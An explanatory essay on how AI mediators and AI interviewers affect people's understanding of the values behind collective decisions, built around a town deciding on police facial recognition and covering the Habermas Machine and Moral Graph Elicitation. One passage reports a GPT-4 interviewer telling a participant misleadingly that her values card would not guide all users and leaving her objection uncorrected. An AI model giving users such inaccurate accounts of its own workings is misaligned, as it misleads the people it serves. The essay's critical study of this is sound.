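# How AI assistance affects human understanding of the values behind collective decisions

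## Collective decisions, values and what it means to understand them

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes together and that binds all its members, as when a town sets rules for its police or a parliament passes a law. Members judge the options by what they think is important, and they seldom agree fully about that. Groups now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to large language models, programs that read and write ordinary text. These systems draft statements that a whole group might sign, interview people about their views and advise voters. Some of the people who build and study them expect members to understand the values behind their decisions better as a result, and others expect members to understand them less well. Comparing these expectations requires defining what a value is and what counts as understanding one.

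### A town and its cameras

Suppose that a town council must decide whether the local police may use live facial recognition in public places, as some police forces in England and Wales already do. According to the *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, a camera films people as they pass and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, the software turns each face into a numerical template, gives each pair of templates a similarity score, and reports a match only if the score is above a set threshold between 0 and 1. An officer reviews the match before approaching anyone. With a higher threshold, the police stop fewer people by mistake but miss more of the people they want. Setting the threshold therefore involves a choice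 between things that residents care about, even though it looks like a technical matter.

The council can ban live facial recognition or let the police use it as they see fit. It can also allow it only for finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes, with signs in the street and independent tests of the software. Safety, privacy and equal treatment are all relevant to the choice.

The safety case is the most concrete. London's Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found without the cameras, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions attributable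 to them.

The privacy objection is that the camera scans everybody. In *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch complains that the technology is "treating everyone who walks by as a suspect by default". Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports the government's answer that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. Whether that is a good answer depends on what one thinks privacy protects, because deletion largely addresses the fear of a lasting record of one's movements but not an objection to the check itself.

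Equal treatment is another concern. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) that researchers had shown many widely used algorithms to be less accurate for women and ethnic minorities, particularly Black women. Software has improved since, but the problem persists. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that the force paused its deployments after a study found accuracy and bias risks, then revised its policies and updated the software before preparing to resume. The law already recognises both concerns. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges. Liberty, the civil-liberties group that supported him, points out that the court found breaches of equality law as well as of privacy rights and data protection law.

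### Values, preferences and reasons

A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge options, such as safety, privacy or equal treatment. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as "a ban first, limited use second, free use last", and it may rest on several values or on none that the person can name. A reason is a consideration that someone offers for or against an option, and it usually combines a value with a factual claim. "The software misidentifies Black residents more often, and the police ought to treat everyone alike" is a reason for a ban. This reason fails if the claim about the software is false, even if the value is sound.

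Hardly anyone in the town will reject any of the three values outright. John P. Nelson's 2026 essay *What Do We Want From AI?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites policy scholar Barry Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90% endorsed physical safety and equal access to civil rights and over 80% endorsed privacy. Nelson argues that such agreement weakens as soon as people apply the values to a case. The residents will disagree about what each value requires of the police and about their value priorities, meaning the relative weight each person gives to different values when making a judgement.

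Two residents may want the same ban for different reasons. A retired teacher objects to the police checking people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. A bus driver could accept the checks, but she expects the mistakes to fall mostly on Black passers-by, including her sons. Their ballots would not show this difference. If an independent laboratory tested the software and found equal error rates for every group, the driver's objection would lose much of its force and she might well support limited use, but the teacher would still object for the same reason.

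Something similar happened in Lansing, Michigan, in August 2026, when the city council voted 7–1 to ask the mayor and police to stop using cameras that read number plates (not faces). WKAR's *Lansing City Council asks mayor, police to end use of Flock cameras* (2026) reports that one resident objected to the collection of data, while a candidate for Congress objected to officials searching people's movements without a warrant. The council president cast the only vote against, but he said he was uncomfortable deciding with only four days' notice, so it would be a mistake to read his "no" as a vote for safety over privacy.

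Surveys have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a Home Office survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, found that 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. But 68% of the sample picked misuse or hacking as a concern, so at least 32% both supported the technology and worried about its abuse. These figures don't show whether those people would support it without safeguards. *Facial recognition in policing*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes public support as conditional on the technology being accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy, and a single figure for "support" omits those conditions.

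### Counting votes and exchanging reasons

Aggregation means combining individual votes, rankings or opinions into one result, as the town would do if it held a referendum on the cameras. Deliberation means exchanging and weighing reasons before a decision. A group that has deliberated usually still votes at the end.

Deliberative democrats are theorists and practitioners who want people to exchange reasons before votes are counted. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write that good decisions come from public debate as well as from adding up preferences. One argument for debate is that it gives people information they could not get from a tally. If the driver explains why she wants a ban, the council learns that a test of the software might win her over, and the teacher learns that the driver may not remain her ally. Another argument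 is that residents who must live under a rule they voted against can fairly ask for a justification beyond being outnumbered. Nelson adds that people's opinions of a new technology change fast as they learn about it, and that positions they have had time to talk through change less.

The Ada Lovelace Institute tried deliberation on this subject. In 2020, its Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the public for 60 hours of workshops. They heard from police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners, and debated what they heard. They then asked for fuller legislation, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use. In late 2026 the government announced a similar plan, for a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics,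 facial recognition* (2026). The government had also held its own consultation, which received 13,845 submissions, so the similarity doesn't prove that the council changed the law. It does suggest that ordinary people with time and information can produce workable conditions, which a yes-or-no question would not have drawn out.

However, counting has the advantage of giving an inarticulate resident as much weight as a barrister. Pournaras and colleagues summarise a chapter in which Sharoff argues that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument, while others struggle to express their experience in terms accepted in debate. Sharoff thinks AI could help by turning everyday experience into clear arguments. Deliberation does not guarantee mutual understanding either. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou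 and Buckingham Shum (2026) report on workshops they ran with 35 people from civic organisations. One of the four recurring difficulties they identified was getting participants to understand each other's viewpoints.

### Four abilities

What would it take, then, for a resident to understand the values behind the town's decision? As a working definition, she understands them to the extent that she can:

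1. say which values are at stake and why they matter;
2. say what each option costs in terms of those values;
3. apply the values to a changed case;
4. state an opponent's reasons in terms that the opponent would accept.

This yardstick is our own and doesn't come from an established test. It overlaps with what philosophers call moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong, not just knowing that it is, but it is less demanding. A resident could do all four things well and still choose the wrong option.

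The teacher can easily name privacy as the reason for her vote, but to understand that value she must also be able to say what people lose when the police can check anyone at any time.

Drawbacks are harder, because every option has some. Under a ban, some wanted people will walk past unrecognised. Limited use would still mean scanning every face in the square, and it might keep some people out of the square altogether. In the Home Office survey, 4% said they would completely avoid an area with live facial recognition, and another 17% would consider avoiding it or spending less time there. Respondents from ethnic minorities were more likely to give one of these answers. So equal error rates alone would not make the burden equal, and the driver would need to understand this before changing her vote.

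Changing the details of a case shows whether a person is applying a value or merely repeating a position. Edward Rosick, a Lansing resident quoted by WKAR, changed them unprompted when he said that he would oppose the number-plate cameras even if they worked every time and the data were perfectly secure, because they prepare the ground for something worse. His objection is clear, whether or not one agrees with it. In the Home Office survey, 306 people answered that using live facial recognition to find suspects is never acceptable. When the questionnaire then listed particular offences, 54% of them accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism, and only 30% kept to "never" throughout. Some may have meant "never as a routine". Others perhaps had not thought of murder until they saw it on the list, or found a box easy to tick. A researcher would have to ask for their reasons to find out. Changed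 cases can test supporters too. Biometric Update reports that the British government plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement, so a shopkeeper who backs the cameras because they catch robbers has to work out whether his reason also supports that use.

Stating an opponent's reasons fairly is probably the most demanding of the four. Chaggar grants that "we all want serious criminals off the street", which most supporters would accept as part of their case, but this leaves out another part. Gikay (2026), responding to the government's consultation, argues that bans also prevent the police from gathering the evidence regulators need to design good safeguards, including against bias. An opponent who hadn't met that argument would not yet understand what she was opposing. A supporter who thinks that objectors must have something to hide also misunderstands the other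 side, since Chaggar's complaint is about the presumption of innocence.

The method of measuring these abilities matters because people can misjudge their own understanding. Felt understanding is what people report they understand, while tested understanding is what they can show they understand, for instance by answering a question about a changed case. A resident may leave a public meeting sure that she understands the issue but be unable to name one drawback of the option she prefers. Another may doubt her understanding but do well when tested.

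Agreement is different from either. In the Home Office survey, only 25% said that they had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, so at least 39% of the sample supported it without claiming to have heard even a fair amount. These answers are also self-reported, and the published findings include no question that tests what respondents knew. Politicians can also vote together for different reasons. Cincinnati's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to request an ordinance limiting surveillance technology, but WVXU's *Cincinnati considers restrictions on surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the ordinance itself may not win a majority. The member who introduced the motion spoke of government overreach, while one of her co-sponsors wanted to ensure that the city would keep using technology to deter crime. So if people in an experiment agree more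 after using an AI system, that does not by itself show that they understand more.

### What AI could do for the town

AI could play several roles in the town's decision. An AI mediator would turn the residents' opinions into statements that the group might accept. An AI interviewer would question the teacher and the driver separately to record what each values. An AI reflector would ask a resident questions to help her examine her view, without recommending one. An AI representative would state opinions or rank the options on behalf of someone who is absent. An AI adviser would tell a resident which option best fits the views she has given it. Some people would instead keep AI in the background, to organise material or map arguments, and leave the residents to work out their values with one another.

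The defenders of these arrangements disagree on four questions. The first is whether people have settled values for AI to find. If the teacher already has priorities, an interviewer can record them, accurately or not. But there is evidence that people form their values partly while being asked about them, and in that case the wording of the questions helps shape their answers.

They also disagree about whether a good decision requires people to understand its reasons. Someone who cares only that the rule is fair and matches what residents want has little reason to object to an accurate AI representative. But someone who thinks citizens should be able to explain the rules they impose on each other would see a problem, because the representative lets them skip learning the reasons.

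Talking with AI may also change people's values. If the driver ends a long conversation with a milder view of the cameras, she may have learned something about them, or the system may have steered her, and she may not be able to tell which.

The last dispute is about whether reliance on AI weakens people's judgement. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading". It is often harmless, as when someone writes a shopping list. The worry is that residents who let software weigh safety against privacy for them this year will be worse at weighing the two next year, when the police ask for something new, and worse at noticing when the software does it badly.

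## AI as a mediator that writes shared statements

No town could give every resident the 60 hours of workshops that the Citizens' Biometrics Council gave its members, let alone repeat them whenever the police want new equipment. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the general problem as a trilemma. Democracies want participation (as many people as possible taking part), quality (people thinking the issue through) and equality (every voice counting the same), but pursuing any two tends to undermine the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each failure. A large-scale vote is open to everyone and counts everyone equally, but voters need not have thought about the question. Thousands of people can argue seriously in an online forum, but organised interests may dominate it. A structured event like the Biometrics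 Council lets people think the issue through and be heard equally, but only a few can take part.

Supporters of AI mediation hope to ease the trilemma by automating the slow, skilled job of finding words that people who disagree can all accept. Their best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which was built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 adults in the UK. The system's language models were already dated when the paper appeared, so the results are only a starting point for judging what a mediator built today could do.

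### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five of the town's residents use the machine to discuss whether the police should have live facial recognition. Each has five minutes to type an opinion in private. Participants in the study wrote 65 words on average, usually stating a position and justifying it. They never spoke to one another, and they knew that an algorithm would write the group's statements. Professional mediators call this arrangement a caucus. The mediator hears each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

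A large language model turns the five opinions into 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.

A second and much smaller model then predicts how each resident would rank the 16 drafts, judging from what that resident wrote. It does this by giving every draft a score, *r*, for every resident. To train it, the researchers took rankings by real participants and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability that a person prefers draft *i* to draft *j* is

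$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

If two drafts have equal scores, the resident is equally likely to prefer either one. If one draft leads by a point, the resident has about a 73% chance of preferring it. The machine sorts the drafts by score to predict each resident's ballot, runs a simulated election with the five ballots, and returns the winning draft. It repeats this procedure to produce several winners, which the residents then read, rate and rank. Their rankings are counted under the same voting rule to choose the group's initial statement.

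Next, each resident privately criticises that statement. The bus driver might complain that it mentions the software's mistakes but not who suffers from them. The language model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement to draft revised statements, which go through the same simulated election. The residents rank the revised statements that emerge from that election, then hold a final vote between the winning revision and the initial statement. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

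AI mediation might help people understand each other's values as well as agree. A resident who would never speak at a public meeting can type 65 words, and a good mediator can put her point into a paragraph that everyone in the group reads. She doesn't need to perform for an audience or defend her side. To write a critique, she also has to compare the group's reasoning with her own and name what is missing, which voting doesn't require.

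### The election inside the machine

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options by counting how many voters prefer each one (Schulze, 2018, *The Schulze Method of Voting*). In the machine, the options are drafts of a statement, but policies make a simpler example. Suppose five residents rank three policies: a ban (A), use only with a judge's warrant for each deployment (B), and a trial with an independent review (C).

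| Ranking, best to worst | Residents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 |

The ban and the trial would tie on a count of first choices, with two each to the warrant's one. Under a rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, the warrant would drop out, its one ballot would go to the trial, and the trial would win 3 to 2.

The result is different when the options are compared in pairs. The warrant beats the ban by 3 to 2, with support from the two residents who rank the trial first and the one who ranks the warrant first. It also beats the trial by 3 to 2, with support from the two who rank the ban first and the one who ranks the warrant first. This makes the warrant a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head to head. The Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if one exists.

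Sometimes no option beats every other, because majorities can run in a circle. Among nine voters, for example, X might beat Y by 7 to 2, Y beat Z by 6 to 3, and Z beat X by 5 to 4. Schulze's method compares chains of victories, giving each chain the strength of its weakest link. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 6, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of only 5. X also beats Y directly with a strength of 7, while the chain from Y back to X through Z has a strength of only 5, so X wins.

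The Schulze method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, a property called independence of clones. This matters because sixteen drafts by the same model will include near-copies. If only first choices were counted, the near-copies of a popular draft would split its support and might let an unpopular one win. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) lists the Schulze method as one of very few established methods that are both independent of clones and monotone, which means that moving an option up a ballot can never make it lose.

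So the warrant is a defensible choice for the five residents, but they can accept it for different reasons. Suppose the two who cast identical ballots, ranking A, B, C, are the retired teacher and the bus driver. The teacher prefers a warrant to a trial because a judge must first find a reason for the deployment, and the driver prefers it because fewer deployments mean fewer mistakes.

The difference can decide the outcome. Suppose a test clears the software of bias, and the driver now ranks the trial first, the warrant second and the ban last, while the teacher's ranking stays the same. The trial then beats the warrant 3 to 2 and the ban 4 to 1, which nobody could have predicted from the original ballots.

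Defenders of the machine can fairly reply that it produces a paragraph, which can include reasons that a tally leaves out. A statement in favour of the warrant could add that some residents fear unequal mistakes and would reconsider if tests ruled those out. Everyone who read it would then see the driver's reason. However, the simulated election picks drafts by their predicted popularity, so that sentence will appear only if the winning draft happens to contain it.

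### How well it did against people

Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups to compare the machine with human mediators. One randomly chosen member of each group was trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus if the others preferred their statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the researchers don't claim more for it. They put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and the people took several minutes. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after controlling for length. Both the humans and the machine worked from the opinions alone, so the comparison leaves out the round of critiques, which may be the machine's best feature.

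A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on two questions that matter more here: whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly and whether it included the minority's view. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine's statements. This seems to rest on a different rating, in which the panel thought the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

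There is stronger evidence that the machine uses people's critiques, at least in ways that they like. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it longer. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups favoured the statements that drew on their critiques.

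### Whether groups became less divided

Participants also rated their own position on the questions before and after each session. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous. The score rose by about eight points on average across the three main experiments. One person joining the majority adds 40 points in a group of five, so this is roughly the rise that would result if one person did so in one out of five groups. The share of unanimous groups in the first experiment rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

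Reading other people's views might have had this effect without a mediator. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. The comparison favours mediation, but it does not test mediation against discussion, because participants rated five paragraphs rather than talking to each other. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that deliberative polls, in which participants receive balanced briefings and talk in moderated groups, reduce the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. It found no such reduction from one-to-one conversations with a language model.

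It is also unclear whether the AI caused the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. They suggest that the caucus procedure itself may bring people together, whoever writes the statement. This would still be good news for the town, because software can run a thousand caucuses in an evening, which trained mediators can't do.

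In surveys at the end of each round, participants said on 60.3% of occasions that their view had not changed, and on 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's. On 66.6% of occasions, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. If the same people answered both questions, then on at least 27% of occasions participants reported no change of mind but still preferred the group's wording to their own. The machine may have helped these people articulate what they already valued, or they may have preferred the group statement because it was longer and better written than the 65 words they had produced in five minutes. The survey can't separate these explanations.

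The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' assemblies, had selected them to be representative of the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023, without expert witnesses, and all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Agreement rose again, and there was some evidence that opinion across the groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For instance, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

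When many separate groups shift the same way after using the same system, either deliberation is working as Habermas expected or the system is influencing them. The researchers tested for such influence by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned towards it. They found no significant link, but the estimate was positive (P = 0.15), so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

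### What happened to minorities

A mediator designed to win approval might please the majority and ignore everyone else. The researchers could check for this because about 77% of rounds in the main experiments began with people on both sides. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so opinion moved towards the larger side more often than towards the smaller one.

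The researchers also measured how far the statements leaned towards "yes" or "no". A program converted every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, the researchers drew a line through the space of these numbers from a plain "no" to a plain "yes", and took each text's place along the line as its position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, exactly in proportion to their size, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The likely explanation is that the initial statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes the objection into account.

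This is the best evidence that the machine does not suppress dissent, but the measure is rough. Positions on the line account for only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. The line also runs from "no" to "yes", so a text's position shows which side it takes but not its reasons. On the question of the cameras, the teacher and the driver would be near the same end. A statement that gave opponents of the cameras their full weight by dwelling on privacy could score as perfectly fair to both women without ever mentioning unequal mistakes.

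### Current claims and admitted limits

The 2026 paper, first presented in April 2025, evaluates the machine against each part of Fishkin's trilemma. It mainly contributes arguments and proposals rather than new experiments.

The 2024 study never had more than five people discussing together, so mass deliberation is an extrapolation. Tessler and colleagues note that the amount of text a leading language model can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. They also propose dividing a town's thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the whole town. Residents could read the statements at each level and see where their points were dropped, which is attractive if the aim is understanding. Neither paper tested this design, however, and Tessler and colleagues warn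 that a system rewarded for approval may give large groups short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for views that no participant expressed. Residents would still have to read, write and come back, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce this effort by letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

Every ballot counts equally in the simulated election, but the ballots are predictions of how participants would vote. Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, showed that the predictions and the simulated election contributed most to the popularity of the statements. If the predictions are less accurate for some people, those people lose influence without knowing it. The paper names speakers of non-standard English as a group at risk, and suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct errors. A larger model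 would not necessarily predict better, since the small prediction model, trained on thousands of real rankings, did better than a much larger and newer one without that training.

Quality is the weakest of the three. The designers deliberately left the accuracy of information aside, and the machine does not check facts. If all five residents wrongly believe that the cameras permanently store every face, the group's statement may be well written and still repeat the mistake. The proposed remedy is to add what citizens' assemblies already have, such as expert evidence and balanced briefings, perhaps with an AI system to answer questions.

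The researchers also concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that some may misstate their opinions to pull the result their way, particularly when it has real consequences. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that the design overrates agreement. The researchers answer that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can record that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. For the town, "we all want independent tests, and we disagree about what should follow if the software passes" would be more useful than a vague paragraph that everyone signs.

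### Approval, agreement and quality

The 2024 study measured approval by asking participants whether they personally agreed with a statement and by having them rank it against others. It measured agreement by comparing their positions before and after. It measured quality using ratings from participants and the outside panel, and the analysis of positions in the text. These are reasonable outcomes to measure for a system meant to write statements that people will accept.

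The surveys come closest to measuring understanding. According to the 2026 paper, participants in the earlier study frequently reported that they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers suggest that participants felt they understood, and they deserve some weight because people who had found the statements alien or confusing would probably not have answered this way. But none of the outcomes in the 2024 paper tests whether participants could demonstrate their understanding, for example by applying a value to a changed case or stating an opponent's reasons fairly.

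Such a test would fit easily into the same 15 minutes. After the final vote, a shopkeeper who supports the cameras could write why the driver opposes them, and the driver could grade the answer. The results would be especially interesting for the 372 people who read each other's opinions in the original words, because their positions did not converge, but they may have learned more about one another's reasons than the groups whose positions did.

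## AI as an interviewer that draws out values

The retired teacher and the bus driver would both tell the Habermas Machine that they oppose the cameras, but the group would learn what each of them cares about only if they happened to type it. Supporters of AI interviewing think groups should ask people directly about the values behind their opinions, and that a language model can question thousands of people well enough to collect those values.

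The most developed proposal is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wrote the paper for the Meaning Alignment Institute with funding from OpenAI, where Lowe was a researcher for most of the project. They intended the method for deciding collectively how ChatGPT should answer morally difficult questions, but a town could use much the same procedure with its residents.

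The Meaning Alignment Institute argues in *OpenAI x DFT* that opinions leave out too much. The World Values Survey, for example, asks some 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith", but never what they think faith or science protects. Rankings have the same fault. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others.

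### Values as things people attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They don't count single words like "freedom" or "privacy" as values, because two people can use the same word and mean different things. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you might want one that is open and where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something you cherish, while the first is just a condition for getting dinner.

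They define an "attentional policy" as a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice, and a value as a set of these policies that someone often uses together in one kind of choice and regards as part of living well. Under this definition, honesty is several values. One person who is trying to be honest attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how the listener might misread him, and a third to whether she can say the words with full conviction. Similarly, the teacher might look at whether the police had a reason before they checked somebody, while the driver looks at who suffers when the software is wrong.

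Klingefjord and colleagues reject the idea of then counting which values are most popular, for two reasons. Different circumstances call for different values, so a total loses information about which values matter in which circumstances. They also argue that because people learn, an average would favour "the fat middle of wisdom" over those who have learned most.

Their alternative comes from Taylor and another philosopher, Ruth Chang. Taylor describes a kind of moral learning in which a person replaces one value with another that corrects its error or omission. Chang argues that a more comprehensive value can settle a conflict between two others, for example by showing when honesty should come before tact. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. This definition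 requires no ultimate moral principle, but it does require that people who disagree can often recognise the same step as an improvement, which is much less obvious for policing than for tact.

### From an interview to a card

Each participant in the trial chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant typed what ChatGPT should consider when answering, and a chatbot built on GPT-4, a leading model at the time, began to interview her.

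The chatbot had four strategies. It usually began by asking a participant what she paid attention to in similar choices. If she answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story from her own life, or for one about somebody she admired. After checking that her criteria were more than means to an end, it produced a values card with a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to attend to. Ninety-seven percent of participants got as far as a card.

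Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, with the participant whose first answer to the abortion question they had rated the most ideological. She wrote that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. Under questioning, she recalled that in college she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome, and that she had since matured in her faith. A questionnaire would probably not have drawn this out of her.

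The card, titled "Religious Adherence", is less impressive. It instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and it lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words she had not used. She approved of it for Christians but objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. This was misleading, since the cards are meant to guide a model that everyone uses. When she said no again, the chatbot asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended with the card unchanged.

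According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied, and most seem to have been. But in the interview the researchers chose to publish, a participant objected twice to something that clearly mattered to her and got no correction. Her main reason for opposing abortion is also missing from her card, "Religious Adherence". Someone who had read only that card could not explain her opposition in terms she would accept.

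The researchers could answer that they had asked how a chatbot should give advice, not whether abortion is wrong. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on how the chatbot should give advice while still disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong. That agreement is useful to a company designing a chatbot, but a council voting on cameras has to settle the policy itself, so it can't set the harder question aside.

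Before showing a participant her new card, the software searched for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it found one, showed her that instead. When the researchers asked about these merged cards afterwards, 95% of participants felt well represented by theirs. Merging is necessary for a group to find out which values its members share, but it meant some people approved a card drafted from someone else's interview.

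### Which value is wiser

Each participant next compared values, including other people's, by reading three short stories written by GPT-4. In each story, a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. In one story for the parenting question, the narrator used to rely on discipline and felt exhausted, then talked with a friend about astronomy and discovered that curiosity worked better. Participants then judged whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Where most said yes, and few thought the change went the wrong way, the software drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's and labelled it with a context, such as "when motivation is an issue". The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

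A small graph shows how the ranking works. "Religious Adherence" is a real card, and so is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which came out on top in the religious part of the real graph. It urges ChatGPT to consider the person's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Add two invented cards, "Scriptural Guidance" and "Wise Mentors", and suppose that participants agreed on three arrows for the same context:

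- Religious Adherence → Wise Mentors
- Scriptural Guidance → Wise Mentors
- Wise Mentors → Faith-anchored personal growth

If the software simply counted arrows, "Wise Mentors" would win by two to one. It uses PageRank instead, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by the links between them. In a simplified form, the score of a card *v* is

$$s(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

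where the sum covers every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, *n(u)* is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and 0.85 is a conventional setting. No arrows lead to "Religious Adherence" or "Scriptural Guidance", so each scores 1. "Wise Mentors" scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7, and "Faith-anchored personal growth" scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. It wins with a single arrow because that arrow comes from a card with strong support of its own.

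Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. Yet nobody in the example compared "Religious Adherence" with the winner. The method assumes that if one value improves on a second, and the second improves on a third, then the first improves on the third. The researchers think this holds for at least one such step but say it needs more research.

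The researchers report one encouraging result. In 60 of the abortion interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in those interviews was "Informed Autonomy". As arrows accumulated, it rose to the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers infer that their method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. But "Informed Autonomy" came up in only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%), and this is one value in one scenario, so the abstract's claim that the process "often" brings expert values to the top is too strong.

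The stories are a bigger worry because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who approves of a change may be judging the values or may just have been persuaded by the story. The researchers acknowledge the risk of model bias and say that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. A study could test this by writing an equally good story about the opposite change, in which a parent gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline, and seeing whether people approve of that too.

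Some conflicts may have no balancing value. The researchers expect this where one side's gain is the other's loss, and they expect such conflicts to appear as circles of arrows in the graph. The process can't resolve a circle, so they suggest separate, personalised models or a vote. Personalisation would work for chatbots, but the town can't have a camera in the square for only some residents.

### Six criteria for a good result

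Klingefjord and colleagues judge their method by six criteria. They wrote the criteria for an "alignment target", the data a developer uses to steer a model's behaviour, but most would also suit a statement of a town's values.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The values give specific guidance, and it is clear where each applies |
| Generalisable | The values carry over to situations that nobody asked about |
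| Scalable | The values get wiser as more people take part |
| Robust | A resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence the result |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values |
| Auditable | People can explore the result and trace where it came from |

The case for auditability is good because anyone with the data can trace a winning card back to the people who contributed to it. The graph also gives more specific guidance than Collective Constitutional AI, the rival the paper criticises most, in which members of the public submit and vote on principles for a chatbot. One of the resulting principles was the vague "The AI should be fun".

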